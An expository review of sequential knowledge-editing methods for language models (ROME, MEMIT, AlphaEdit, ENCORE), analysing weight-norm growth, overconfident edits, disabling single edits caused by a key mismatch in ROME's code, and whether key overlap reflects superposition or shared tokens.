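According to the growing-weights explanation, a long sequence of edits causes damage by making the edited matrices too large. The usual measure of their size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As the norm rises, the edited layers produce longer output vectors, which eventually overwhelm the contributions of the other layers. This would harm every task that depends on those other layers, including tasks that share no facts with the edits, where the evidence for the overlap explanation is weakest.

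Gupta and colleagues make the argument most fully in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, later retitled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing Requires Better Regularization*.

### One long vector in a sum

A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. Its attention part and its feed-forward part each add an output vector to a running total, the residual stream. The vector that determines the next token is therefore a sum over the whole model:

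h = h₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢ

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, aᵢ is the attention output of layer i, and mᵢ is that layer's feed-forward output. Editing the matrix W in layer i changes mᵢ.

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues reduce this sum to two vectors. Let a be the output of the edited layer and b the sum of everything else, and suppose that editing multiplies a by k. The squared length of the new total, s = ka + b, is

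‖s‖² = k²‖a‖² + 2k(a·b) + ‖b‖²

The first term grows with k² and soon becomes much larger than the other two, so s is about as long as ka. The cosine of the angle between s and a approaches 1, so s points in almost the same direction as a. If a and b are perpendicular and both have length 1, their sum is 45 degrees from each. Doubling a brings the sum within 27 degrees of a, and multiplying a by ten brings it within 6 degrees.

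The model rescales the stream to a roughly standard length before each attention and feed-forward part, and again before it picks the next token, so the extra length would do little harm by itself. The harm comes from the rescaling, which weakens b when only a grows. In the example, b makes up 0.71 of the rescaled sum at first but only 0.10 once a is ten times as long. Whatever b encodes then reaches the later layers at a seventh of the strength they were trained on. If a and b had both grown tenfold, the rescaled sum would be unchanged. On this account, the damage depends on how much the edited layers grow relative to the others.

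### Growth in the weights and in the outputs

Gupta and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They made 10,000 edits to each model in sequential batches of 100, using EMMET in place of ROME. In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change layers 4 to 8. By the end, the norm of the edited matrices had grown to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. The norm rose with every update. The layers before and after the edited ones kept their original norms.

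To find out whether the outputs had grown too, the researchers ran 30,000 Wikipedia passages through the model before and after editing. They measured the length of every vector that an attention or feed-forward part added to the stream, then divided each length by the total. Layer 8's share rose from 1 percent to 7 percent with AlphaEdit and to almost 40 percent with MEMIT. The combined share of all the layers that MEMIT edits reached 85 percent. Share of total length only approximates influence, because long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, but at 85 percent the edited layers almost certainly dominate.

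These shares rose faster than the weights. If each of the five edited layers started at about 1 percent, as layer 8 did, then a combined share of 85 percent means that their outputs grew about a hundredfold relative to the rest of the model. If outputs grew in proportion to the weight norm, a tenfold increase in the norm would not produce that change. Either the outputs on ordinary text grew faster than the norm, or the unedited layers began to contribute less.

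A larger matrix does not necessarily produce longer outputs on ordinary text. AlphaEdit aims to confine its additions to directions that ordinary text never uses, which would raise the matrix's norm without changing the outputs on Wikipedia text. But even with AlphaEdit, layer 8's share rose sevenfold. The growing-weights explanation therefore also depends on some overlap between keys, though not between particular facts.

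In a companion paper, *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 XL after 100, 500 and 2,000 sequential ROME edits to layer 17. Up to that layer, the residual stream was as long as in the unedited model. After it, the stream was shorter, and by layer 40 of the most heavily edited model it was about half as long as in the unedited model. The two-vector case predicts the opposite because it assumes that b stays fixed while a grows. In a real model, b includes the outputs of later layers, which depend on the edited layer's output. The later layers may be producing smaller outputs because their input no longer resembles what they received in training.

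Another test in the companion paper supports this reading. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the unedited model to tell which of two layers a stream vector came from, and the classifiers were almost always right. On the edited model, they started to fail just after the edited layer. After 2,000 edits, vectors from one layer often fell in the region that another layer's vectors had occupied before editing.

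### Growth that does no harm

The companion paper also shows that the norm of the edited matrices grew in every case when Gupta and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MEND. MEND trains a small network to turn gradients into weight changes instead of using a closed-form formula, and in GPT-2 XL it edits layers 45 to 47, close to the output. The growth is therefore not limited to ROME's formula or to the middle layers.

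But ordinary training also makes weights grow. The researchers examined three versions of Llama-2-7B that another group had trained further on programming. One was trained on 20 billion more tokens of Python code. The other two were trained on 110,000 questions and answers, one by full fine-tuning and one by LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. The norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices rose in all three, and the researchers report no resulting harm to performance.

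They suggest that the growth was harmless because all the matrices grew together, so no layer grew relative to the others. This fits the arithmetic of the two vectors, but they did not test it, for instance by training a single layer until its norm rose as much as it does under editing. Other differences could also explain the contrast. Fine-tuning usually changes the norm by far less than a factor of ten, and it keeps correcting the model's errors on real text, which an editing formula does not do.

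### Why each edit adds to the norm

Adding one matrix to another can make it smaller as well as larger, so it needs explaining that editing always makes it larger. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive the change exactly for a ROME edit. In the simplest version, which leaves out the key covariance,

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖vₙ‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁kₙ‖²) / ‖kₙ‖²

The formula follows from writing the update as δkᵀ/‖k‖², where δ is the edit residual. Expanding ‖Wₙ₋₁ + δkᵀ/‖k‖²‖² gives the old squared norm plus two terms, ‖δ‖²/‖k‖² and 2δ·(Wₙ₋₁k)/‖k‖². Since vₙ = Wₙ₋₁k + δ, these terms sum to the difference of squares in the formula. With the covariance restored, the same equation holds for whitened keys and a correspondingly rescaled matrix.

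The norm therefore rises exactly when the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. The new vector will usually be longer, because the gradient search for v keeps making the new answer more probable, and lengthening the vector is probably one of the easiest ways to do that.

Liu and colleagues found that growth in the weights causes further growth. As ‖W‖² rose, the squared lengths of both the old and the new value vectors rose roughly in proportion, with the new ones rising faster, while the length of the keys hardly changed. On average, each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by about the same factor, slightly above 1, so the growth is exponential. In sequential MEMIT editing of Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did rise almost linearly, and edit success fell as it rose.

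Exponential growth would explain a long, mild decline followed by a sudden collapse. A norm that doubles every 100 edits is twice its original size after 100 edits and 32 times its original size after 500. The same feedback would also lengthen the residuals, which would speed up any damage from overlapping keys.

### Overconfident edits

Gupta and colleagues name overfitting to the edited facts as a second cause. ROME and its successors keep raising the probability of the new answer after it is already the model's most likely output. The researchers measured this effect by editing 1,000 facts one at a time. On CounterFact questions, the unedited Llama-3-8B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.49, while edited answers reached up to 0.99.

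Their remedy is to stop the gradient search once the new answer is the most probable token after every random prefix, or a few steps later. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The combined editing scores come from separate runs of 10,000 sequential edits.

| Method | Probability of edited answer | With early stopping | Combined editing score | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0.99 | 0.61 | 66.0 | 74.4 |
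| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.41 | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.33 | 61.9 | 72.8 |

Early stopping raised every score, so overconfidence seems to cause some of the damage. But it doesn't explain why some methods do more damage than others. EMMET was the most overconfident of the three methods, yet it had the best combined score before early stopping. General abilities lasted longer with early stopping under MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but not under EMMET.

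Overfitting and norm growth are probably not separate causes. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.99 usually takes a longer value vector, which adds more to the norm.

### Restraining the weights

A correlation between growth and damage is weak evidence that growth causes the damage, because almost everything about a model changes as edits accumulate. Gupta and colleagues therefore constrained the growth directly by adding a third term to MEMIT's objective, λₙ‖Ŵ − W₀‖², which penalizes distance from the original weights. The solution is MEMIT's formula with λₙI, a multiple of the identity matrix, added inside the inverse.

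This formula has no term for facts from earlier batches. In a sequence, W₀ must therefore be the matrix left by the previous batch, since otherwise each batch would erase the one before. The penalty restrains each step, but the total distance from the original weights can still grow. The term λₙI changes both the size of the update and which inputs it affects.

The researchers call the combination of this penalty and early stopping ENCORE. They tested each part separately in the same runs of 10,000 CounterFact edits.

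| Version of MEMIT | Llama-3-8B: combined score | Llama-3-8B: generation entropy | Llama-2-7B: combined score | Llama-2-7B: generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1 | 373 | 67.9 | 443 |
| With early stopping | 57.2 | 561 | 73.9 | 542 |
| With the penalty | 71.9 | 367 | 74.9 | 540 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 73.7 | 524 | 76.0 | 560 |

On Llama-3-8B, unchanged MEMIT ended at chance on all three parts of the combined score. The penalty alone raised that score by almost 22 points, three times the gain from early stopping. It also preserved general abilities for much longer than unchanged MEMIT. On Llama-2-7B, the penalty accounted for most of the improvement in general abilities, but Llama-3-8B kept its abilities through all 10,000 edits only with both the penalty and early stopping. After editing with ENCORE, each layer's share of the total output length was close to its share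 in the unedited model, as the explanation predicts. The researchers tested general abilities with only 100 questions for each of six tasks, which gives a standard error of up to five percentage points per task, so they could have missed small losses.

These results undercut Gupta and colleagues' claim that norm growth is "importance hacking", a shortcut by which edits succeed because the edited layers override the rest of the model. If edits depended on that shortcut, restraining the norm should have made them less successful, but the share of successful edits on Llama-3-8B rose from 50 to 86 percent. Under MEMIT, where the edited layers dominated most, the model no longer favored the new answers over the old ones. The dominance of the edited layers therefore explains the damage better than it explains why edits succeed.

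Liu and colleagues intervened on the value vectors instead. They first made trial edits to the unedited model and recorded the typical length of the new value vector, about 5.3 in Llama-3-8B. In the real sequence, they edited one fact at a time and rescaled each new value vector to this length before computing the weight change. They counted a model as collapsed at the first checkpoint where its combined editing score was 60 or lower.

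With MEMIT, rescaling delayed the collapse of Llama-3-8B from 400 to 1,500 edits and that of GPT-J from 1,600 to 3,200. With AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B had collapsed by 4,000 edits without rescaling, but the rescaled version lasted through all 20,877 edits in the dataset without collapsing. The rescaled version's scores on most language tasks also stayed stable to the end, although paraphrase detection declined noticeably. With the other methods, scores on these tasks fell close to zero, typically within the first 4,000 edits.

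Rescaling lets the models survive more edits because it stops the vectors from getting longer, not because it weakens the edits. When Liu and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits, each starting from the original Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's combined score was 88.5 without rescaling and 89.2 with it. For the quarter of edits that rescaling shortened most, the score fell by about a point. The exact target length hardly mattered either, since targets between 4.6 and 6.0 all gave scores of 83 or 84 after 4,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

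These experiments also suggest why penalizing each step may not be enough. AlphaEdit includes such a penalty, but its norm still doubled in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. According to Liu and colleagues, the value vectors keep lengthening unless they are limited directly, and even small steps toward these lengthening targets add up.

### Damage that remains

The entropy results for Llama-3-8B are the clearest problem for the explanation. With the penalty alone, the combined score recovered, but generation entropy stayed at 367, slightly below the 373 of unchanged MEMIT. Liu and colleagues report 568.5 for the unedited model, so the text was still highly repetitive. Early stopping restored the entropy to 561, but the combined score stayed low. The collapse on this model therefore had at least two parts that responded to different remedies. On Llama-2-7B, the penalty improved both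 measures.

The penalty also did not help most other methods and models. With EMMET on Llama-2-7B, even the penalty strength that worked best for editing lowered the combined score from 76.3 to 74.1 and made general abilities worse. A stronger penalty left general abilities about the same but lowered the combined score to 72.6. Gupta and colleagues found no large benefit for AlphaEdit either, and they leave open why MEMIT is the exception. Even with MEMIT, the penalty raised the combined score on GPT-2 XL only from 74.2 to 74.5. After 10,000 zsRE edits with unmodified MEMIT, Llama-3-8B still answered 96 percent of the edited questions correctly, and the penalty reduced this to 90 percent. Restraining the weights rescues a model that is collapsing, but otherwise it helps little or makes the results somewhat worse.

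Restraining growth also does not protect related facts. ENCORE left Llama-3-8B with a neighborhood score of 60.1, and AlphaEdit with rescaled value vectors left it at 60.4 after twice as many edits. The unedited model scores 89.8, and chance is 50. Some of the neighboring subjects may have been among the thousands of edited ones, which would account for part of the loss. Even so, these models kept most of their general abilities while losing about three-quarters of their advantage over chance on related facts. Norm growth explains the collapse of abilities well, but the confusion of neighboring facts appears to have another cause, and overlapping keys are the obvious candidate.

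Other researchers read the growth as a sign of a deeper change. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracked how strongly the edited matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and hypothesizes that accumulated edits break the original pairing of keys and values. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes the loss of abilities to noise that moves the matrix away from its original state. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), protecting the directions that the matrix stretches most also limited the growth of its norm, so the growth may result from damage to those directions. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* traces stability to an equivalence between making edits in sequence and making them all at once, which casts doubt on the need for elaborate penalties.

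The growth may come mostly from a minority of edits. Liu and colleagues sorted 4,000 CounterFact facts by how much MEMIT would change the original Llama-3-8B to edit each one. The harm from the first 300 edits depended on the order. The combined score was 84.9 when they started with the smallest changes, about the same as in the dataset's own order, but 51.5 when they started with the largest. With rescaled value vectors, the score was between 90 and 91 in every order.

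## Single edits that break the whole model

In extreme cases, a single edit changes the weights so much that it ruins the model. Gupta and colleagues discovered these disabling edits in their 2024 study of forgetting, while applying ROME to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. The edited layer's weights moved further from their original values in steps, and forgotten edits spiked at each step. Eventually one step was large enough to ruin the model.

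The edit behind that step successfully stored the new fact with ROME, but everything else failed, including all four language tasks. GPT-J continued a sentence about *The Tonight Show* by repeating "CBS" and a prompt about the language of Kentucky by repeating "Finnish". It continued a prompt about Toronto's twin city with a jumble of short words and punctuation.

To test whether the collapse depended on earlier edits, the researchers made each disabling edit on an unedited model, and the model still broke. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights by 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ on their normalized scale, compared with 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for a normal edit. These averages differ by a factor of about 400, though the researchers describe the gap as three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1,000.

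### How often one edit is enough

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched all of CounterFact for single edits that break a model, applying each edit to the original model. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 sentences of ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

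To check that perplexity indicates lost abilities, researchers edited three models to 23 levels of perplexity and tested each version on standard tasks. Scores fell as perplexity rose, and the researchers counted a model as collapsed once its perplexity passed 1,000.

By this measure, single ROME edits broke GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21, out of 21,919 facts. All three rates are below 0.4 percent, which helps explain why earlier evaluations missed the problem. Those evaluations reported averages, often over a sample of facts, and a few broken models hardly change an average. The damage in each case was severe. The worst edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to about 180,000 and lowered its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 71 percent to 53 percent, close to chance.

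The usual editing scores can fail to reveal a collapse even when researchers examine a single edit. After an edit changed the maker of the program Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 and a PIQA accuracy of 55 percent. Yet its locality score was perfect, and its generation entropy of 612 did not indicate repetitive text. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, got a locality score of zero but barely changed the model's perplexity and PIQA accuracy.

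### Two keys in one formula

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues found nothing in ROME's objective that would explain why some updates were so large. They then found that the released code did not match the published formula. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently identified the same fault in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*.

ROME's derivation uses only the averaged key k. The code also computes a second key, u, from the plain prompt with no prefix. The published formula contains k in four places, and the code substitutes u in two of them:

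Ŵ = W + (v − Wu)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹u)

Multiplying this matrix by u gives exactly v, so the model returns the new fact when it reads the plain prompt, and a disabling edit therefore counts as a success.

The trouble comes from the denominator. In the published formula, it is kᵀC⁻¹k, the squared length of the whitened key, which is positive for any nonzero key. The code instead uses kᵀC⁻¹u, the inner product of two different whitened vectors, which is zero if they are perpendicular, however long they are. The substitution makes little difference when the two whitened vectors point in similar directions, but when they are nearly perpendicular, the code divides by a number close to zero.

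Under the published formula, another key k′ receives the fraction p of the edit residual, where p is the overlap coefficient. Under the code, it receives

kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹u = p × (kᵀC⁻¹k / kᵀC⁻¹u)

The factor in parentheses does not contain k′, so it is the same for every key. A tiny denominator therefore magnifies the drift of every other fact and every ordinary word.

Yang and colleagues measured the denominators for the edits that caused a collapse and for 1,000 normal edits. They then replaced u with k throughout the formula, calling this version C-ROME (Consistent-ROME), and repeated the edits.

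| Model | Average denominator, normal edits | Average denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | Perplexity in collapse cases, ROME | Perplexity in collapse cases, C-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The researchers label the edited models' perplexities as maxima, but their appendix gives a different maximum, 179,186, for GPT-2 XL's collapse cases. Whichever figure is correct, making the keys consistent brings the perplexity almost back to its original level.

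If the averaged keys of these subjects have the usual whitened length, the factor for GPT-2 XL is about 9.60 / 0.04, or 240. A key that overlaps with the edited one by p = 0.1 would then receive 24 times the residual, and a key with only the chance overlap of 0.0125 would receive three times the residual. Since one residual is long enough to change an answer, the edit would affect almost any text the model processes. These changes would also all lie along the direction of the residual, which may be why some broken models keep repeating one word.

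The numerator of the update formula contributes much less than the denominator. In GPT-2 XL, the numerator's average size was 169 in collapse cases and 80 in normal ones, and in Llama-2-7B it was smaller in collapse cases. Dividing the average numerators by the average denominators gives a weight change about 500 times larger than normal for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. This rough estimate is close to the factor of 400 that Gupta and colleagues measured directly.

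Both of the other explanations also apply to a disabling edit, because it affects other facts whose keys overlap with the edited fact's key, and it makes the weights grow enormously. One division by a very small number is enough to cause this, even if the overlap is small and the model has had few earlier edits.

### Why the subject has to come first

The code mixes the two keys in every edit, so something else must explain why only a few facts cause a collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly all of those facts is a single common word that starts the prompt. Examples include "France is a part of the", with NATO changed to FIFA, and "Scotland's capital city is", with Edinburgh changed to Beijing. The tokenizer turns such a word into one token, so the unprefixed key u comes from the first token of the text, while the averaged key k comes from the same word after a prefix.

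A name with several tokens, like "Space Needle", is safe even at the start of a prompt, because ROME takes the key at the subject's last token, which is not the first token of the text. Most CounterFact subjects are names with several tokens, which probably explains the low rate of collapse. The questions in zsRE usually put other words before the subject, and single edits from zsRE caused no collapses in GPT-J.

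Yang and colleagues used this pattern to create more edits likely to break the model. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false statements about well-known one-word subjects placed at the start of the prompt. Applied one at a time with ROME, 469 of these edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 1,000. That is a third of them, roughly a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. The others may have been harmless because the tokenizer splits many common names into several tokens.

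First tokens have unusual keys whether or not anyone edits them. In their follow-up paper, Yang and colleagues plotted keys from GPT-2 XL in two dimensions and found that the first tokens of ordinary prompts formed a separate cluster with the unprefixed keys from the collapse cases. When they put random text in front of the collapse prompts, the keys moved back among the normal ones. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but first-token keys were also tightly clustered in the full space. In the edited layer, they lay an average of 0.58 from their common center, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. The key of a first token therefore depends very little on which word it is.

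Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid this kind of collapse because their tokenizers add a start token to every text, so the subject is never the first token. With the start token removed, all three collapsed on the same facts as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

Yang and colleagues suggest that first tokens are unusual because, in a model that reads from left to right, they cannot take in information from any other token. First tokens looked like other tokens in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can take in information from every other.

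The researchers also tested the position embedding, the vector that encodes a token's place in the text. Giving the first token the position embedding of the second reduced the average perplexity of GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 19,878 to 1,398, but it barely helped GPT-J. Position embeddings therefore contribute to the problem in GPT-2 XL but don't fully explain it.

Research on a different question suggests a more specific mechanism. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the typical entry. In GPT-2 this happens only at the first token. When the model rescales the stream before a feed-forward part, these entries almost entirely determine the scale, so the other entries shrink nearly to zero and the vectors of all tokens with massive activations become nearly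 the same.

ROME computes its key from this rescaled vector, so massive activations would make the keys of first tokens similar to one another and different from all other keys. This would fit the measurements in GPT-2 XL, but the connection is an inference. Yang and colleagues did not find the tight clustering in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, which also have massive activations, and this may count against the inference. However, they don't specify whether they removed the start token for this comparison. If they left it in, the words they measured were not the first tokens.

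Gemma models could be used to test whether massive activations cause the mismatch. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B show massive activations on a sample sentence only when it begins with the start token. If these activations cause the mismatch, the original ROME code should not break these models on one-word subjects when the start token is missing.

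### Subjects that end in a period

The 21 facts that break Llama-2-7B have subjects that end in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." and "Robert Allan Ltd." These failures don't involve the first token, but the denominators are again close to zero and C-ROME again prevents the collapse, so the immediate cause is the same mismatch between k and u. Yang and colleagues could not explain why a final period makes the two keys so different, and they did not pursue the question because such cases are rare. Editing the same 21 facts did no harm to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, for instance, the highest perplexity after any of these edits was 44.0, compared with 41.7 before editing.

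Massive activations may be responsible here too. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B they occur at the first token and at the first period or line break. Oh, Shin and Oh (*House of Cards*, 2024) found that adding the start token removed the massive activations at the first period in Mistral-7B but not in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B had none at periods with or without the start token. Of these three models, only Llama-2-7B collapses on subjects that end in a period.

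In a plain prompt, the period after "Jr" is usually the first one in the text, so u would come from a token with massive activations. The sample prefixes that Gupta and colleagues list, such as "Today is a sunny day", appear to end in periods. After such a prefix, the subject's period would no longer be the first and would have a normal key. Averaging over these prefixes would give a k very different from u.

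One of the 21 subjects, "Bandai Co., Ltd.", also has a period after "Co", so it fits this account only if the tokenizer merges that period with the comma after it. If the account is right, recomputing k with prefixes that contain no periods or line breaks should make k and u similar and stop the collapses.

### Repairing the formula

Gupta and colleagues' correction, r-ROME, is the same as C-ROME and uses the averaged key k everywhere. They also tested p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key u everywhere. Both versions removed the extremely large updates, so the cause was mixing the two keys.

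The table shows their results for GPT-J on the same 5,000 CounterFact facts. They made the edits separately, each on a fresh copy of the model, and then in sequence.

| Score | Original ROME | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined editing score, separate edits | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Neighborhood score, separate edits | 75.8 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Combined editing score, sequential edits | 57.5 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
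| Efficacy, sequential edits | 62.4 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Neighborhood score, sequential edits | 52.1 | 59.5 | 52.6 |

r-ROME raised the neighborhood score for separate edits by almost five points. Less than half a percent of the facts produce disabling edits, so removing those edits cannot explain a gain that large. The mismatch probably also increased spillover from ordinary edits, by making many denominators somewhat too small. On GPT-2 XL, though, the score rose by only 0.6 points.

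When edits were made one after another, r-ROME kept nearly all the edited facts, and GPT-J no longer lost its general abilities all at once. But the neighborhood score still fell from 80.6 for separate edits to 59.5 for sequential ones, where 50 is chance. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on the language tasks continues to decline as more edits are made and that the updates keep getting larger. They regard this as a limitation of ROME itself, which their correction does not address.

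With consistent keys, edits to the facts that used to cause a collapse usually fail. Yang and colleagues found that with C-ROME, only 5 percent of these edits succeeded in GPT-2 XL, 31 percent in GPT-J and 19 percent in Llama-2-7B. The corrected formula stores the new value vector under k, but the test prompt has no prefix and so produces u. The share of the residual that u receives is the overlap coefficient, kᵀC⁻¹u / kᵀC⁻¹k, which for GPT-2 XL is about 0.04 / 9.60, or 0.4 percent. The small number that caused the collapse as a denominator is now the numerator, so the edit has little effect on the test prompt.

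The researchers work around the problem by putting one of the random prefixes from the editing stage in front of the test prompt. Efficacy then rises to 100 percent in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91 percent in Llama-2-7B. Success on reworded prompts remains limited, at 17 percent in GPT-2 XL compared with 42 percent for normal facts. The prefix is not a full repair, because people do not ordinarily put random text before a question, but it does confirm that the edit is in the weights and that the plain prompt fails to trigger it.

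### Collapse with and without the fault

Disabling edits account well for the sudden collapses under the original version of ROME, including their timing. If 85 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts disable GPT-J, a random sequence of edits should reach the first of them after about 255 edits on average. For GPT-2 XL, with 77 such facts, the average is about 280. A random sample of 1,000 facts has only a 2 or 3 percent chance of containing none. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the models collapsed between roughly 100 and 1,000 edits, which is consistent with these estimates.

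This makes the older sequential results harder to interpret. When a model collapses under the original code, the cause may be a single disabling edit rather than fact overlap or weight growth that built up over the sequence. This doubt applies to the experiment in which Hu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-J forget unrelated facts, if they used the uncorrected code.

Yang and colleagues combined the collapse cases of all three models into a set of 107 distinct facts. They edited these facts in sequence, and did the same with 107 ordinary facts. After the ordinary ROME edits, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 37.5, almost the same as its original 37.3, and performed nearly as well as before on six tasks. After the collapse cases, its perplexity was above 100 billion. Disabling edits therefore seem to cause nearly all of the harm ROME does to this model's general abilities over the first hundred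 or so edits.

The mismatch does not explain the gradual loss before a collapse, the decline that continues under r-ROME, or why MEMIT eventually fails. Gupta and colleagues took the fact at which GPT-J collapsed under sequential MEMIT editing and edited it first, and the model survived. They suggest that MEMIT is safer because it spreads each edit over several layers. Its formula offers another reason, since the constant λ keeps the denominator away from zero.

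Yet MEMIT also did much worse on the dangerous facts than on ordinary ones. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 68,500 after all 107 dangerous edits and 99.8 after the ordinary edits. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL intact, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. Some other property of these facts must therefore make them harmful. Many of the subjects are very common words, and some of the new answers are absurd, such as placing Spain in Antarctica. Either could make an edit more disruptive under any formula, but Yang and colleagues did not test them separately.

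## Whether the measured overlap is superposition

Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap between keys to superposition, but two subjects can have overlapping keys for at least three reasons. Their names may share tokens, as "Afghanistan" and "Kingdom of Afghanistan" do. The subjects may be related in meaning, like two basketball players, so that the model represents them similarly. Or the model may have too few dimensions to give every feature its own direction, so that unrelated features get overlapping directions. Only the third is superposition in the sense of Elhage and colleagues.

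The three causes of overlap would produce different patterns of spillover. If shared tokens are responsible, spillover should mainly affect facts about similarly spelled names, and it may disappear in layers where the model has combined the tokens into a whole name. If related meaning is responsible, an edit would mostly harm facts related to the edited one, and a larger model might not reduce the harm. If the model lacks capacity, an edit could also disturb unrelated facts, but spillover should be smaller in larger models.

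### Names that end in the same token

Hu and colleagues' main examples come from layer 0, the first layer. One pairs the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. The researchers predict that an edit in this layer changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. The other pairs Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1, which have an overlap coefficient of 1.00 in GPT-J even though they come from rival companies. Hu and colleagues take such values as a sign that the facts themselves are closely related.

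Both pairs also have names that end alike, and the researchers read each key at the subject's last token, so a shared last token could explain the overlap. The following check is an inference from their tables and the models' design, not a published result.

In GPT-2, attention comes before the feed-forward part of the same layer, so even a key in layer 0 contains some information about earlier tokens. In GPT-J, the two parts run in parallel on the same input. In layer 0, that input is the vector for a single token, with no position embedding added, so the key depends only on the subject's last token. Any two subjects with the same last token have identical keys in this layer and an overlap coefficient of exactly 1, whatever they refer to.

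GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which always separates digits from punctuation. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" therefore both end in the token "1", so their coefficient has to be 1.00. The surnames Mayakovsky and Bukovsky almost certainly share a last token too, probably "ovsky", because their published coefficient in GPT-J is 1.00 in both directions. For two whitened keys a and b, if the coefficient p is 1 in both directions, then a·b = ‖a‖² = ‖b‖², so ‖a − b‖² = 0 and the keys are identical.

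All seven GPT-J pairs with a value of 1.00 fit this account. Besides the two examples, the pairs are two names for Croatia, two for Afghanistan, the University of Washington listed twice, and two pairs of people whose surnames end alike (Trabaud with Rambaud, and Ulyanov with Nekrasov). The table compares three of the seven pairs with three whose last tokens differ, and gives the larger of the two directions' values for each. If a pair is not on the published list of the 20 largest values, the table gives the smallest value on that list as an upper limit.

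| Pair | Same last token? | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | Almost certainly | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Croatia, Independent State of Croatia | Yes | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | No | 0.71 | 0.68 | at most 0.07 |
| Nokia N70, Nokia N80 | No | 0.61 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |
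| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | No | at most 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

In GPT-J, two versions of the same web browser overlap by at most 0.07, while operating systems from different companies overlap completely. The names of the operating system Windows 2000 and the sports car Honda S2000 both end in "2000", but the tokenizer uses different tokens for "2000" after a space and after a letter, and the overlap between the two products is only 0.13.

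GPT-2's keys in layer 0 also reflect the token's position and the tokens before it, so names with the same ending should have similar but not identical keys. The measured overlaps between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky fit this. Hu and colleagues put them above 0.95 in all four models they list, but their tables give 0.87 to 0.98 for the three GPT-2 models, depending on the direction. The high overlap between the two browsers in GPT-2 doesn't require related meaning either, because the names share most of their tokens.

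An edit to Windows 8.1 in layer 0 of GPT-J would therefore change the layer's output wherever the token "1" occurs. But MEMIT edits later layers, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name, so the pairs at 1.00 are not evidence that ordinary MEMIT edits overwrite a few other facts at full strength. Without that evidence, the most defensible version of the claim that drift grows linearly loses its support.

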